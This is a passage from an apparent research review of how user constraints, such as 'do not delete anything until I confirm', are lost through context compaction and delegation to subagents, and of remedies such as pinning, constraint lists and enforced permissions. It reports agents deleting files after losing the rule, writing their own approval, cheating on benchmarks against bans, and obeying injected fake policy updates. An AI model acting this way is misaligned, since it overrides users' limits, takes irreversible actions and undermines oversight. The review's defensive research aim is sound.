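Real constraints also fit their surroundings better than planted ones. Wang and colleagues tested whether this helps them survive summarization, using 126 constraints that people had written in descriptions of software problems and the sessions in which agents tried to solve those problems. Open models' summaries kept 21% to 29% of these constraints, compared with 2% to 19% of planted ones when averaged over the three kinds of history. Some agents had repeated the constraint while working, which gave the summarizer more than one chance to include it. But all the models lost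 more than 70% of the real constraints, so the less natural wording and context of planted constraints explain only a modest part of their loss.

For a constraint like "do not delete anything until I confirm", given to a capable model in an ordinary coding session, 64% is probably a better guess than either headline figure. The 64% figure applies to a single compaction.

### Keeping what the next step needs

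*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* hypothesizes that some instructions survive better than others because a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task. It needs to know what to build, but it can keep working without knowing which files to leave alone, at least until it changes one of them.

Agents can also recover much of what a summary omits by looking at their own files, which helps explain why task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how often compaction occurred. Half-finished code shows which features exist, but not that the user wanted to review each change. A benchmark that measures only whether the program works will miss most lost constraints.

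In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more evidence that it matters where information is stored. They took tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, had twelve newer models compact its history partway through, and let the agent finish. It then succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. Success in coding rose from 64% with early compaction to 86% with late compaction, because more of the work was already in files. In online research, where the evidence existed only in the history, success fell from 53% with early compaction to 35% with late compaction. Some failures began when a summary presented tentative evidence as settled and the agent stopped searching. The agent always received the original task instruction again, so the experiment does not measure lost constraints, but it shows that compaction can strip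 hedges from an agent's own findings.

The hypothesis fits the sixfold difference in real sessions, but repetition might explain it equally well. People and agents keep discussing a feature while they build it, whereas a user may mention a forbidden file only once. Wang and colleagues found that repetition improves retention, so feature requirements could survive merely because they appear more often. Researchers could separate the two explanations by planting both kinds of constraint equally often in the same session.

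The hypothesis also doesn't explain why models dropped constraints even when explicitly asked to include them in the summary. Perhaps the models didn't recognise that an early instruction still applied, or they used the limited space for technical details.

### Whether agents then break the rules

Chen has the most direct evidence that losing a rule changes behaviour. With GLM-5.1 as the agent, the agent broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the summary omitted it. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, violations fell to zero. The agent also committed no violations with the full history of 5,900 tokens, so a history of that length did not by itself cause violations.

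Chen also swapped summaries between models. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The agent matters too, although Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarizer and not on the agent. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate ranged from 33% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 93% for DeepSeek itself.

Chen had three models judge whether the summaries of 81 compacted sessions still contained each session's rule, and took the majority verdict. One judge called every rule lost, so a rule counted as surviving only if the other two both judged that it had. Agents broke none of the 18 rules that survived and 40% of the 63 that were lost.

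Wang and colleagues reached a similar result with agents that were free to write a reply or call a tool. For six constraints, compliance was 28% without the constraint, 32% after compaction and 99.7% when they added the constraint back after the summary. But it was only 73% when the constraint was at the start of the uncompacted history. Long histories therefore reduce compliance somewhat even without summarization.

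Evidence from the long coding tasks is much weaker. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports in its main text that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules could not have started it. The appendix shows that this is true mainly of Claude Opus 4.6, which first broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. The two GPT models did so in only 1 of 21. In 15 of those 21 runs, the first violation came after a summary had dropped the rule.

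Those 15 runs don't prove that the omission caused the cheating. The GPT models' summaries dropped most of the rules nearly every time, so even a violation at a random moment would usually have followed such a summary. The cheating could also have caused the omission, because a model that is already cheating may be less likely to restate the rule against it.

A fairer comparison is to check each rule after each compaction, leaving out runs that had already cheated. Agents broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a kept rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). This difference could easily be due to chance, and all 26 violations concerned the ban on using the internet. The gap between dropped and kept constraints in the real coding sessions (29% against 19%) was just as uncertain. It was widest for process instructions, where agents violated four of the seven dropped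 ones that came up again and three of the 19 kept ones, but these numbers are very small. Scope exclusions showed no such gap.

The experiments and the coding sessions can both be right, because a missing rule does harm only when the agent has an occasion to break it:

extra violations = share of rules dropped × share that come up again × rise in violations when the rule is missing

In Chen's 81 sessions, summaries dropped 78% of the rules, every rule came up again because the final request was designed to test it, and violations were 40 percentage points higher without the rule. Multiplying these figures gives a 31-point increase in violations from summarization. In the real coding sessions, summaries dropped 19% of constraints, about half of those came up again, and violations were 10 points higher, which gives an increase of about 1 point if the 10-point difference is not just chance.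 An agent sorting an inbox with a working delete tool is much closer to Chen's sessions, since every message it reads gives it another opportunity to break the rule.

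## Constraints passed from one agent to another

A user's constraint can also be lost when an agent delegates part of a job, because the other agent may see only the first agent's brief.

### How a handoff works

A coordinating agent splits up the user's request and writes a brief for each part. When a subagent finishes, the coordinator usually sees only its final answer. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a working system of this kind. Its subagents can't see the coordinator's conversation, so they rely on the instructions, notes and files the coordinator attaches.

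Nothing forces a brief to be complete. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that a brief is ordinary prose, not a form with required fields, so its accuracy depends on how well the coordinator writes. Some products offer an alternative, such as the "fork" in Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent starts fresh, but a fork inherits everything the parent agent has, including any constraints in the conversation.

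The archive instruction from the opening example might pass through three levels like this:

1. The user tells the coordinator: "Free up disk space by deleting files in the archive folder, except the audit records, but do not delete anything until I confirm."
2. The coordinator tells a subagent: "Find files in the archive folder that we could delete to free up disk space. Skip the audit records."
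3. The subagent tells a second subagent: "Clear out the 2019 subfolder to free up disk space."

The coordinator had a good reason to leave out "until I confirm", because finding files deletes nothing and it planned to ask the user itself. But the first subagent never received that condition, so it could not pass it on. It also dropped the exception for audit records and changed "find" to "clear out". The second subagent therefore deleted the files, and nothing in its brief suggested that it should ask anyone.

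The second subagent may well have a delete tool. Under the delegation rules in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for systems of this kind, subagents inherit the parent's tools and workspace permissions by default, but each brief has to be self-contained. A subagent that inherits a delete tool therefore won't know the rule about when to use it unless an agent writes that rule into the brief.

Missing constraints are harder to notice than other gaps in a brief. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows, lists delegation with insufficient information as a recurring failure, after which the receiving agent asks for clarification or stalls. An agent that has to send an email will notice that it has no address, but the agent clearing out the 2019 subfolder can finish without noticing that its brief left out a constraint.

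No published study appears to measure how many of a user's constraints reach subagents' briefs. The closest experiments passed along maths problems, search requests, lists of facts and the rules of invented games.

### Relays that had to repeat everything

Zeng's relay experiment most closely resembles the archive case because its twelve-fact briefs included prohibitions. One brief, about a software migration, limited when the new version could go live and ruled out undoing a database change. Zeng tested five message formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names and numbers verbatim, a fixed set of labelled fields, three-part statements (subject, relation, object), and a flat list of labels and values.

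After six relays, a strong model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) retained at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, while a small model with 1.5 billion parameters retained between 61% and 82%.

Neither the main results nor the appendices show whether prohibitions survived as well as names did. This doesn't matter for the strong model writing prose under the precision instruction, because it kept all 1,200 facts in 100 briefs. In its worst format, however, the strong model lost 2.7% of the facts, or about one for every three twelve-fact briefs. If each brief had one prohibition and every loss fell on it, about a third of the briefs would have lost theirs. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average loss is consistent with it.

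Under the precision instruction, the small model seems to have lost facts at a roughly steady rate. It kept 96.2% of them at the first relay, and losing 3.8% of the remaining facts each time would leave 79% after six relays, close to the 82% that Zeng found. With labelled fields, it lost 20% at the first relay, when it had to convert the prose, but only another 4.7 percentage points over the next five. Zeng suggests that a fixed field makes a fact easier to copy by giving it a stable place. A chain of weak models might therefore keep more constraints if the briefs had a field for them, provided the first agent filled it in correctly.

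Accurate copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third relay by the small model, and the wrong name was still there after the sixth relay in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The later relays could not have corrected it because the right name no longer appeared in the message. Similarly, if the coordinator's brief changes "until I confirm" to "after checking for duplicates", later agents will receive the wrong condition even if every relay copies the brief perfectly.

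Zeng told every relay to reissue the complete brief. In one test, the strong model also had to work out which item was most urgent before passing the brief on, which changed retention by no more than 1.4 percentage points in any format. Capable models can evidently carry a prohibition across six handoffs when their job is to repeat everything, but a coordinator's job includes deciding what each subagent doesn't need to know.

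### Stages that had to condense

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, tested how much the sender's instructions matter. They had 21 open models solve maths problems in several separate calls, or stages. Only the first stage read the problem, and each later stage read only the previous stage's output. In a second run, the later stages also saw the original problem, so that

cost of the handoffs = accuracy with the original problem shown − accuracy without it

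Withholding the original problem reduced accuracy most for Gemma 3 12B, on 200 problems from a set of 500 mathematics problems. With four stages, the model solved 55.5% of them when the original was shown and 15.0% when it was not. A single call doing all the work solved 79.5%. On another set of problems, showing text with the same layout but nearly all the words blanked out recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the benefit came from the problem's content and not from a longer prompt.

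The loss averaged 15.2 points when the first stage had to list the quantities and the question, and 3.9 points when it had to restate them in its own words. Those pipelines also differed in other ways, sometimes including the number of stages. A cleaner comparison changed only what the list had to contain. Adding "every relationship stated between them" to the request reduced the loss for all nine models on the first set of problems, and for three of four on the second. Gemma's loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0.

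Suppose a problem says that one tank holds 40 litres and another holds five litres less than three times as much. A list of the quantities (40, 5 and 3) includes every number but doesn't show how to work out the second tank's volume. Similarly, a list of the things in the archive instruction would include the archive folder and the audit records but not show that the user wants to delete files from the folder and keep the records.

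Naming what to preserve helped here, as it did with certainty in rewrites and with lasting constraints in compaction summaries. But a request to "keep every constraint" might work less well than these results suggest, because a subagent can finish its job without the user's constraints, whereas the final stage here needs the relationships to get the right answer.

Bu and colleagues also tested which stage should see the original problem again if only one can. When one handoff condensed the problem, showing the original to the stage after that handoff worked better than showing it to the stage before, for all seven models on both sets of problems. For Gemma, this recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that showing the original to every later stage would have recovered. If the same holds for delegated jobs, the user's own wording is most useful to the agent that is about to act, and giving it only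 to the coordinator isn't enough.

*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports an even steeper fall. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly on its own, 41.2% in a chain of two stages, 43.5% in a chain of three and 22.5% in a chain of five. Most of the drop came at the first handoff. However, the first agent was told not to answer, and the later agents never saw the question or its options. The figures therefore show how badly agents do when the message leaves out the question itself, a more basic omission than a missing constraint.

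Their theory is more useful here. They prove that a chain of agents can't outperform an ideal decision-maker who sees everything the chain started with, unless some agent brings in new information, such as the result of a database search. They also derive what a message costs. Let Y be the correct decision, H the original information and M the message. With a logarithmic score, which penalises confident errors heavily, the cost is

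loss from the message = I(Y; H | M)

The information a message loses can be measured by how much the original instruction would still reveal about the correct decision to an agent that has read the message. Suppose the original instruction allows an agent to delete files in an archive folder, except audit records, which make up a tenth of the files. If a brief omits the exception and gives no other hint about which files to protect, the original would still provide about 0.47 bits of information per file to an agent deciding what it may delete. If the agent is working in a subfolder with no audit records, the exception would provide no information, so omitting it would be harmless.

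The formula assumes an ideal reader who knows that some files may be off limits. An agent that doesn't know about the exception will probably treat every file as permitted, so the damage can be greater than the formula implies.

### Notes written from notes

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied what happens when each message is based on the previous one. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, scoring from 0 to 5 on each attempt. Either a single agent made eight attempts and kept its whole history, or eight agents made one attempt each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. This was enough space to convey the rules. The games' designer had stated each game's rules within the same limit, and every model averaged at least 4.6 with the designer's notes.

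All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. Over the last four attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 3.77 in the chain and 4.41 alone. To find out why, Liu took three models and, for each, ran two further versions of the experiment on the ten games where that model had lost the most. GPT-6.1 Sol scored as follows.

| What each new attempt started from | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
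| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| The same agent's own history | 4.24 |

Replacing the agent caused no detectable loss, since a new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every attempt. Letting the writer of each note consult the full record recovered 1.82 of the 2.59 points lost, or 70%. The share recovered was 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. These percentages may not be typical, because Liu selected the games for their large losses. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or 61%.

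Asking for a better note achieved little. With the same 300-character limit, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 when it had to revise the inherited note and 1.57 when it had to list what it had confirmed, ruled out and left open. The maths pipelines differed, plausibly because a stage that receives the whole problem can include the relationships when asked, whereas a player can't write down a rule it hasn't worked out.

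The notes also provide a rare measurement of both loss and restoration. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol stated a rule correctly, the next note also did 89% of the time. When a note lacked a rule, the next one included it 14% of the time. At these rates of loss (11%) and restoration (14%), the formula for settling levels predicts that 44% of the rules would eventually be missing. The notes levelled off with about half of the rules missing or wrong.

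Players restored missing rules by coming across them in the game. A subagent can't rediscover a user's order that way, because nothing in the archive folder shows that the user wanted to confirm each deletion. If constraints had an 89% chance of surviving each handoff and none were restored, only 44% would remain after seven handoffs. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since playing may also have helped agents keep the rules they already had.

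Liu concludes that no kind of rule was especially hard to write down. In the group of games with the largest losses for the strongest models, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes correctly stated between 4% and 27% of the rules of each kind. In the other games, they stated between 37% and 69%. Those ranges leave room for real differences between kinds of rule. The rules closest to prohibitions are those about what ends an attempt, and exceptions made up only 11 of the 323 rules and have no separate result. So the finding doesn't contradict the evidence from coding sessions, where summaries dropped constraints on scope about six times as often as feature requirements.

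A more important difference is that Liu's agents had to discover the rules, whereas a user states a constraint outright. The games closest to that situation are the 13 that GPT-6.1 Sol solved within two attempts as a single agent, and on those the chain lost only 0.03 points. Agents seem able to pass on a rule once they understand it, at least when the next agent needs the rule to succeed.

Writing from the original should also help when agents pass on orders. In the archive example, the first subagent could have included "until I confirm" if it had seen the user's message when it wrote its own brief.

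### What delegation adds, and what gets lost on the way back

A brief can also contain limits that the user never set. In *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026), four models looked up facts such as the publication years of books. Each model either searched the web itself or had to delegate every item to a copy of itself. For facts that predated the models' training cutoffs, average accuracy was 77% both ways. For more recent facts, it was 75% without delegation and 66% with it.

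One cause was that coordinators added wrong details. When the request was for the release year of the 2026 novel *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 asked a subagent about a song with the same title. The subagent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified whether a recent title was a book, film or song, it named the correct type only 6% of the time. Checking whether the brief kept every word of the request would not catch this error, because the title was unchanged.

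Caveats can disappear when a subagent reports back to the agent that delegated the task. When a website refused access to a page, an agent doing its own search could see the failure and try another source, whereas a subagent could return an answer without mentioning the problem. On items where access was refused, accuracy was about 73% for single agents and 54% for agents required to delegate. The gap may partly reflect harder items, since access wasn't necessarily refused on the same items in both setups. Telling subagents to report such failures brought only limited gains.

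Delegation also has an advantage that could outweigh some of these losses. Agents tend to make more mistakes as their histories grow, and a subagent starts with a short one. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) measured both the errors from long histories and the losses from handoffs on a ledger-reconciliation task. From this they predicted that agents handling five transactions each would start to beat a single agent at a depth of ten transactions. The divided system did better every time in their tests on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions. They used only one model and one task.

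The compliance rates that Wang and colleagues measured allow a similar estimate for constraints: 73% with the constraint at the start of a long history, 99.7% with it after a summary and 28% without it. If a constraint in a brief worked as well as one placed after a summary, and p is the share of briefs that include it, delegation would match the long history when

99.7p + 28(1 − p) = 73

This gives a p of about 63%. If the coordinator included the constraint more often than that, delegating would produce better compliance than doing the whole job in one long session. Still, 73% compliance is a poor standard for a rule about deleting files.

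### How instructions differ from research claims

A coordinator writing a brief chooses what a subagent needs, much as a press officer chooses what will interest reporters. Both usually shorten their source and can drop an exception without leaving an obvious gap. In those respects, the research on science news is a reasonable guide to what can go wrong in a brief, although an instruction is easier to protect than a research claim.

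An agent can often copy a constraint in full, whereas a news story can't reproduce the whole paper it reports on. The archive instruction, for example, has only 23 words. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system whose coordinator must pass on the user's original input word for word as the task description. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), subagents receive the original question along with their own part of the task.

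Copying the user's first message to a subagent leaves out any constraints the user adds later in the session. A copied sentence can also change meaning when its sender changes. If a coordinator forwards the user's instruction "do not delete anything until I confirm", the subagent may take "I" to mean the coordinator and accept the coordinator's approval in place of the user's.

Even a subagent that understands the condition may be unable to see whether the user has confirmed. *SARC* (2026) describes this as a general problem when constraints pass down through several levels of agents. It proposes checking the constraint at the level closest to the action that still has the necessary information. In the archive example, the coordinator would have to hold back every deletion until the user replied.

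A subagent can also ask questions, whereas few newspaper readers can question the scientists behind a story. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, subagents can request a change to their task or resources. This helps if a subagent realises something is wrong, but one told to "Clear out the 2019 subfolder" has little reason to ask unless it is cautious about deletions in general.

Another safeguard is to check the work against the original instruction. In *ScopeAct* (2026), which covers agents that operate phones, one agent compares the phone's final state with the user's instruction and delegates again if any requirement is unmet. This can complete an unfinished job, but it cannot restore a file that an agent has permanently deleted.

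The reviewer also needs the source. In a later version of their paper, Ao and colleagues had agents assign resources to tasks using short reports. The first plans were right in five of eight cases. A reviewer with the same reports also got five right, while one that could request the complete records got all eight. The sample is tiny, but the reason for the difference applies more widely. The plans already made the best possible use of the reports, so the remaining errors came from information the reports lacked. Similarly, a reviewer who has only the brief can't find a constraint that the brief omits.

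Finally, a coordinator may be right to leave out a constraint. A research claim reaches readers the writer can't list in advance, so its limits will probably matter to someone, but a coordinator writes its brief for a known agent with a known task. An agent that only measures the size of the archive folder doesn't need information about the audit records, which would just lengthen its brief.

Retention is therefore harder to interpret for briefs than for science summaries. A fair test would put known constraints in users' requests, let coordinators delegate the work, and count a missing constraint as a loss only if the subagent could break it. The test would also have to follow the job to the last agent. In the archive example, "until I confirm" is irrelevant to an agent that only finds files, but becomes essential if that agent delegates to one that deletes them.

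## Storing constraints apart from the summary

Software can protect a constraint from careless summarizing by keeping a copy somewhere else. It can keep a separate list of constraints, or put the user's exact words back after every compaction. It can also build the limit into the agent's tools, so that the agent can't break it. This instruction shows how the methods differ:

> Do not email anyone outside the company, except our lawyers, until the contract is signed.

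It combines a scope limit (anyone outside the company), an exception (the lawyers) and a condition (until the contract is signed).

### A list of constraints

Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5 9B, read each user message as it arrived and list any instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. The model restated each instruction in one sentence and left out any it was unsure about. It also saw the agent's previous reply, which helped it interpret messages like "do that going forward", and the existing list, so that it wouldn't add the same constraint twice. At compaction, the software placed the list after the summary.

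| History | Retention in the summary | Retention in the list | Compliance with summary alone | Compliance with list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

The compliance test offered two answers, only one of which obeyed the constraint, so 54% is close to guessing. Adding the original constraint after the summary gave 94% to 98% compliance, so the list did almost as well. Telling the summarizer to preserve constraints never raised retention above 38% in the chat histories.

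The small model probably did better because it read one short message at a time, while the summarizer had to find a single sentence in 100,000 tokens and also record the state of the work. The extra step took at most 13 seconds for a chat history with hundreds of user messages.

These results may be too optimistic for ordinary conversations. The planted constraints began "For the rest of this session", which made the small model's decision much easier, and users often leave such words out. The list was also least reliable for limits on what an agent may do, such as an instruction to draft emails but not send them. It kept 97% of preferences, such as metric units, but 88% of these limits, and only 83% of them in the chat histories.

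The small model may also drop exceptions when it rewrites constraints. None of the 15 test constraints contained an exception, and the judge accepted shortened versions. If the original constraint made an exception for the lawyers but the list said only "Don't email anyone outside the company until the contract is signed", the judge might well count the constraint as retained, but the agent would refuse to write to the lawyers.

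The small model extracts constraints only from the user's messages. This prevents a web page or an incoming email from adding rules, but the list will also lack any company policy that the agent found in a document.

### Pinning the exact words

Chen proposes "pinning", in which the software copies a rule into a block that the summarizer can't change. After every compaction, the software inserts the block word for word and checks that the rule is still in force in the new context. "Except our lawyers" would survive any number of compactions, provided the first copy included it.

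In tests without an adversary, pinning reduced violations from 30% of sessions to zero, across 189 sessions with seven models. A second set of 270 sessions also had no violations, so the true rate in that test is no more than about 1.4%. The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

Pinning didn't make agents too cautious either. Chen gave them 84 requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing a colleague or buying something below the spending limit. Agents with a pinned rule carried out 99%, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. However, these requests were easier than an email to a lawyer, which only the exception permits. In the opening scenario of Chen's paper, an agent under a ban on outside email correctly refuses to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer, but the same refusal would be a mistake under the instruction above.

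Chen acknowledges that pinning works only for rules the software can quote. A user who writes "They still haven't signed, so let's be careful who hears about this" has implied a limit without stating a rule to pin. Each test session also began with one clearly stated rule, so the tests don't show how often software would find the sentence to pin in an ordinary conversation.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose adding a check on the summary. Software would collect constraints from the user's messages before the agent read any outside material. After compaction, a model would look for each constraint in the summary, and a fixed rule would block or repair the summary if any were missing. They note that the check's overhead and the share of real losses it would catch are still unknown.

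A simpler option is to replace old tool results with placeholders and leave the rest of the history, including the user's own words, unchanged. In tests on software repair, agents solved as many problems this way as with summaries, at lower cost. But the tests didn't measure whether constraints survived, and the method saves little space in a long chat with few tool results.

### Permissions that software enforces

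A pinned rule is only text, so an agent can disobey it. Muruaga (2026) makes this point in *Bounded Agents* about the prompt "always ask before deleting", which does not prevent deletion the way a locked tool does.

In *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026), a separate program checks each action the agent proposes to take with its tools against a written policy. If the policy allows the action, the program issues a signed permission for that action on a particular resource, with an expiry time and a limited number of uses. A second program checks the permission before the action goes ahead. In a banking example, the permission covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds. In tests where tool results contained hidden malicious instructions, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 with this system in place.

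Compaction can't weaken such a policy, because the policy isn't part of the history. For the email instruction, the policy could list the addresses of the company and its lawyers, and the email tool would refuse to send to any others. Ordinary permissions are often too broad for this. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a standard permission such as "email.send" doesn't specify who may receive the email or why.

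The permission system can also check where an address came from. It would accept a lawyer's address that the user supplied, but reject one that appeared only in an incoming email claiming the lawyers had moved.

Permissions can also limit subagents, even when their briefs omit a constraint. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends that an agent pass on only the permissions a subtask needs. Muruaga's system calculates this automatically:

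subagent's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ permissions for the subagent's role

forbidden combinations = parent's combinations ∪ combinations for the subagent's role

If the coordinator may email colleagues and lawyers, and a subagent's role allows it to email colleagues and clients, the subagent may email only colleagues, regardless of its brief. Forbidden combinations, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an outside email, accumulate with each handoff. Muruaga ran 99 tests on chains of two to eight steps, and the software correctly allowed 23 cases and blocked 76.

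Those tests show that the software applies its rules consistently, but not that the rules match what a user wanted. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a model may choose the initial permissions, and cryptography only stops later agents from widening them. If the initial policy left out the lawyers, every subagent would inherit the mistake.

It can also be hard to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. Ibrahim and Li (2026) explain in *Overlaying Governance* that this depends on the agent's field of work. For example, "anyone at the law firm" is wider than "our lawyers", but a program that checks only the part of an email address after the @ sign would treat them as the same.

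The condition "until the contract is signed" is especially awkward in Muruaga's system, where permissions can't widen during a session. Once the contract is signed, the agent should be free to email anyone, but the user would have to start a new session to allow it. Ibrahim and Li instead attach conditions to a permission and check them at every request, so the software could look up whether the company's records list the contract as signed. This works only if a person or a trusted system keeps the record accurate. If the agent can change the record after reading an email that says "all signed!", the limit depends on the agent's judgment again.

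The table shows how the methods handle each part of the instruction.

| Part of the instruction | List or pinned text | Software permission | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not email" | Reminds the agent | Blocks the email tool | Whether a calendar invitation or shared document counts |
| "anyone outside the company" | Reminds the agent | Checks every recipient, including anyone copied in | Whether a contractor with a company address is an outsider |
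| "except our lawyers" | Survives in a pin, but a rewritten list entry may omit it | Allows approved addresses | Who counts as "our lawyers" |
| "until the contract is signed" | Stays in the text even after the signing | Checks a trusted record | Which contract, and whether both sides must sign |

An agent could also pass every check and still defeat the purpose of the rule, for example by asking a colleague to forward the draft to a client. Muruaga explicitly puts this problem out of scope, since the system limits which actions an agent can take but doesn't judge whether a permitted action is the right one.

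Enforcement can also prevent agents from completing legitimate tasks. In Muruaga's tests on office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, the completion rate fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some blocked actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report a drop of at most 4.18 points under attack, but they used different models and policies.

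Many written rules have no software enforcing them. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on agent instruction files in which 84% to 96% of the security rules had no matching control. Those rules offer protection only if the agent reads and obeys them.

### Outdated and conflicting constraints

The list that Wang and colleagues tested can only grow, so a constraint stays on it even after the user cancels it. This could cause trouble with two of their test constraints, one not to ask for confirmation before running commands and the other to wait for the user's go-ahead. Each test session contained only one constraint, but a user who switched from one of these to the other would end up with both on the list. The agent could follow the newer one, but that would be wrong if the user had meant it for a single task.

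Research on agents' memory suggests that removing outdated entries matters. Shah and Kathrotia describe a study in which agents whose memories only added entries performed worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Removing contradicted entries kept the agents accurate. The study concerned facts, but the email instruction also goes out of date when the contract is signed.

To remove a constraint safely, the software must verify that the request came from someone entitled to make it. In one of Chen's tests, a recent message contained a fake policy update attributed to the organization running the agent, and violations rose from zero to 17% despite pinning. Labelling the pinned rule as one that the conversation couldn't override reduced the rate only to 10%. Chen concludes that real updates need to arrive through a trusted channel outside the text the model reads.

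Surapani and colleagues note that a permission may remain valid after the task is finished or the user has changed the instructions. An expiry time limits the damage, but it can also interrupt an unfinished job.

The length of the list seems to be a smaller problem. Agents committed no violations in 60 sessions when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others. At 47 tokens each, a dozen rules would take up about as much space as an average summary in Wang and colleagues' experiments (roughly 550 tokens). That is very little in a context window of 100,000 tokens or more. But a longer list is more likely to contain outdated or conflicting entries, and users are less likely to check it.

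### Rules that the agent disobeys

When the constraint was restated after compaction, the agent still made deletions in 13 of 100 inbox sessions, down from 30. It obeyed the constraint in the other 87%, a lower rate than in the tests of the constraint list.

The inbox was a harder test. In the list experiment, the agent answered one question immediately after seeing the constraint. In the inbox experiment, the software gave the reminder once, and the agent then read more and more email, with many opportunities to delete something. Even a small chance of disobeying adds up. If an agent obeys 99% of the time and has 14 independent opportunities to break a rule, the chance of at least one violation is

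1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 13%

Repeating the constraint before every action might help, but Wang and colleagues repeated it only once. More reminders might not have helped in the sessions where the agent wrote its own approval or called the delete tool while asking for confirmation.

A delete tool that required real approval would have blocked those deletions. Muruaga's system requires a single-use approval for high-impact actions. Each approval is tied to the exact action and its details, and an agent can't create one by writing that the user agreed.

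Surapani and colleagues warn against requiring approval for everything, because people who receive too many requests start approving them mechanically or grant a broad "remember my approval" that removes the protection. They recommend asking for approval only when the decision matters, and showing the exact action, what it affects and which sources led to it. Before approving a deletion, the user would then see the list of files and could notice that it included the audit records.
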